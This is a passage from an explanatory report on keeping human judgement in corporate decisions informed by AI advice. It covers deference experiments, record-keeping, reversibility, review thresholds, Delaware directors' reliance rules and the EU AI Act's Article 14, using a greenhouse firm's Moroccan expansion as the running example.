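The tool's gaps affected the two groups differently, and the difference is statistically significant, although the fall among the less confident people could be due to chance. The two effects cancel out almost exactly on average, so a firm that tested such a tool on all its staff at once might conclude that it had no effect. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, while their actual accuracy made no detectable difference.

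The gaps in advice seem to have kept confident people from becoming less willing to accept it. Those who received advice every time grew less willing as the experiment went on, while those whose AI sometimes gave none stayed about as willing as before. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly comparing advice with one's own view is tiring, and confident people did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

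The experiment leaves two large gaps on human agency: the AI withheld advice at random rather than when it was unsure, and its advice was never wrong. The experiment therefore shows that confident people can stay more open to good advice, but it did not test whether they would become better at rejecting bad advice. The results also give reason for caution about having people write down their own answer first. Everyone had chosen an answer before seeing the advice, yet the less confident people still abandoned theirs about seven times in ten, sometimes for an option that was no better.

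The greenhouse firm could instruct its model to write "not enough evidence" in place of any figure it can't trace to a source. The model would then estimate the rent and wages in Morocco but not the demand, and the committee would see that it has to research demand itself. This depends on the model detecting when it lacks evidence, and current models often produce wrong answers in confident language.

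### Recording who proposed what

A one-page record might show that the head of service proposed the repair option before anyone consulted AI, that Morocco came from the model's first list, and that an assistant dropped Canada to save space. Each director adds a reason for the final choice. If gas prices double two years later, the committee can see whose reasons depended on the price of gas.

Such records carry legal risks. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that the other side in a lawsuit may obtain directors' prompts, and that directors who expect to be quoted may speak less freely. If a company keeps a full transcript beside its approved minutes, the other side can also argue that the minutes left out the real discussion. Goodwin recommends keeping approved minutes as the only official record and deleting other material on a fixed schedule,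 unless a legal dispute requires keeping it. The company could follow this advice and still put the one-page record in the minutes, but it would lose the drafts that show how the model's wording changed before it reached the board.

### Sorting by reversibility

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests matching oversight to the task. It recommends stricter limits on tasks whose results are hard to verify and on tasks that people can't easily undo, such as making a financial trade as opposed to drafting an email. The paper doesn't test this framework.

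The greenhouse firm can divide the Moroccan plan in this way. One manager can accept the model's suggestions for translated brochures. A year of selling through the distributor needs the committee's approval, and a five-year lease needs every measure in the table. Dividing the plan also helps show why the firm would probably do better to sell through the distributor before signing the lease, since this order keeps the option value of waiting.

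Staff may be tempted to call a choice reversible to avoid the extra work. Small steps can also combine into a commitment that is hard to reverse. After the brochures, the distributor and ten newly trained fitters, withdrawing is expensive, even though no single decision was irreversible. The committee should therefore classify the whole plan as well as its parts.

### A date and a condition

Before the launch, the committee decides when it will reconsider Morocco and what result would count against staying. Suppose a good market would bring an average of 20 orders a year and a bad one 10, and that growers order independently. Random variation makes some mistakes unavoidable, but the committee can choose whether it would rather risk leaving a good market or staying in a bad one.

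| Reconsider if the first year brings | Chance of flagging a bad market | Chance of a false alarm in a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 orders | 92% | 10% |
| Fewer than 12 orders | 70% | 2% |

A false alarm leads to one extra meeting, while a missed warning could mean another year of losses, so the higher threshold is probably better. It would be worse if missing the target automatically closed the warehouse. The committee has to set the threshold in advance, because by the end of the year the people who championed Morocco will have reasons to explain away a bad result, and a model can help them write the explanation.

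### Why approval alone is weak

Many firms' only safeguard is a person who approves the AI's recommendation. That person can reject a proposal but may not notice what was left out of it.

People may have the formal power to reject a recommendation but little practical ability to use it. *Strategic Adoption of AI-Enabled Decision-Making Systems* (Albabtain, 2026), a plan for doctoral research, describes three possible obstacles: rejecting a recommendation may take extra forms and a second signature, managers' targets may reward them for following the system, and responsibility may be spread so widely that nobody feels obliged to object. Albabtain plans to vary some of these conditions in an experiment but has no results yet.

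Defenders of approval reply that having to sign off on a decision changes a manager's incentives. A manager who will have to explain a failed launch has a reason to phone the distributor first. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments offer some evidence for this. People in them rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they were paid for accuracy and given feedback.

But accountability can also make people defer more to AI. Suppose a manager loses 1 unit of reputation for a failure after following the AI and 3 for a failure after overruling it, and that overruling succeeds exactly when the AI is wrong. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, the expected loss is p for following it and 3(1 − p) for overruling it. The manager overrules only if p is above 75%, and so would sign a recommendation that is 70% likely to be wrong. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. Sign-off therefore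 works best when a firm judges managers by the questions they asked and the reasons they gave.

### When deferring is reasonable

All these measures slow decisions down, and as models improve, people may reject more good advice. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. A committee overrules it in 20 of the 100, correcting 6 wrong answers and replacing 14 right answers with wrong ones. The firm makes 82 correct decisions, when it would have made 90 by always following the model.

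This objection is strong where a firm can count its results, as it can with quotations or tax questions. With strategic decisions, it may never learn whether the model is right 90% of the time or 60%. It also makes few such decisions, so a week's delay before signing a five-year lease does little harm. Most of the measures still let a committee take the advice, but give it something to compare the advice with.

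Deferring to AI can be a reasonable exercise of agency when the responsible people chose the question, have evidence that the model answers this kind of question better than they would, and would notice if that stopped being true. Tomašev and colleagues call matching trust to actual ability "trust calibration". A chief executive might let a model decide the tax treatment of leases because the firm's accountant checked its last fifty answers and found one mistake. The chief executive doesn't understand the tax rules but has a good reason to defer, and can withdraw the permission. There is no such record for questions about entering Morocco.

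### Directors' duties and protected reliance

Company law mostly governs how directors decide and leaves the choice to them. Dutch law would apply to the greenhouse firm, but the best-known rules are Delaware's, where about two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors in charge of each company and requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system can't serve on the board.

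Delaware directors must inform themselves of all important information reasonably available before they decide. If they do so, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest, courts normally won't second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. Lawyers call this the business judgement rule. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duty by approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting with too little information. Delaware now lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies do.

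Section 141(e) of the same law makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records, or on information from the company's officers, employees and board committees. The protection also applies when they rely on information from "any other person", if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

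An AI tool probably doesn't qualify. *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026) notes that it fits none of these categories, and that every case so far has concerned information that people produced. Goodwin adds that the rule assumes a source who can be held to account, and that raw AI output isn't naturally a company record either. A company that sells AI is legally a person, but it doesn't give a professional opinion on Morocco just because its model generates one.

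A board that wants the protection of Section 141(e) should therefore have a qualified person check the analysis and present it as their own. Mojica leaves open whether directors are protected if that person also relied on AI. Their case would be weak if they never asked whether the person had used AI, since the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, stresses that the section doesn't protect blind reliance. British law seems similar. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a director who follows a model's output without thinking critically risks breaching a statutory duty.

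Directors do not break the law merely by consulting AI without this protection. They can treat its output as one input among several and still benefit from the business judgement rule. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, argue that AI could increase how much information directors have to gather, which would make it harder to defend a board that ignored a useful tool.

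Courts have settled little about when directors may rely on AI advice. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risks. Such a claim would concern how a company uses AI in its business, so a ruling might not settle whether directors can rely on AI advice in their own decisions.

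*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that courts should go on deferring to directors only where AI informs their judgement and doesn't replace it. It also warns that oversight can turn into paperwork. The measures above carry the same risk, since a busy director could have a model write the "first judgement" they were supposed to make before consulting it.

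### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

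People who are aware of a bias may still be swayed by it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough, and that testing for compliance will be complex.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of them.

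Most corporate strategy will fall outside Article 14 even then, because the Act classifies systems by what people use them for. Annex III lists uses such as education, employment and assessing a person's credit, but not choosing a country to enter, however much money is at stake. If the greenhouse firm used AI to screen applicants for its new warehouse, or to decide which designers to dismiss, that system would normally count as high-risk. The Act is mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a badly chosen market mostly harms the firm that chose it.

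Another duty in the Act does apply to strategic work and is already in force. Companies that use AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate it on their behalf (Data Protection Report, 2026). At the greenhouse firm, the duty would cover the assistant who turns the model's replies into committee papers.
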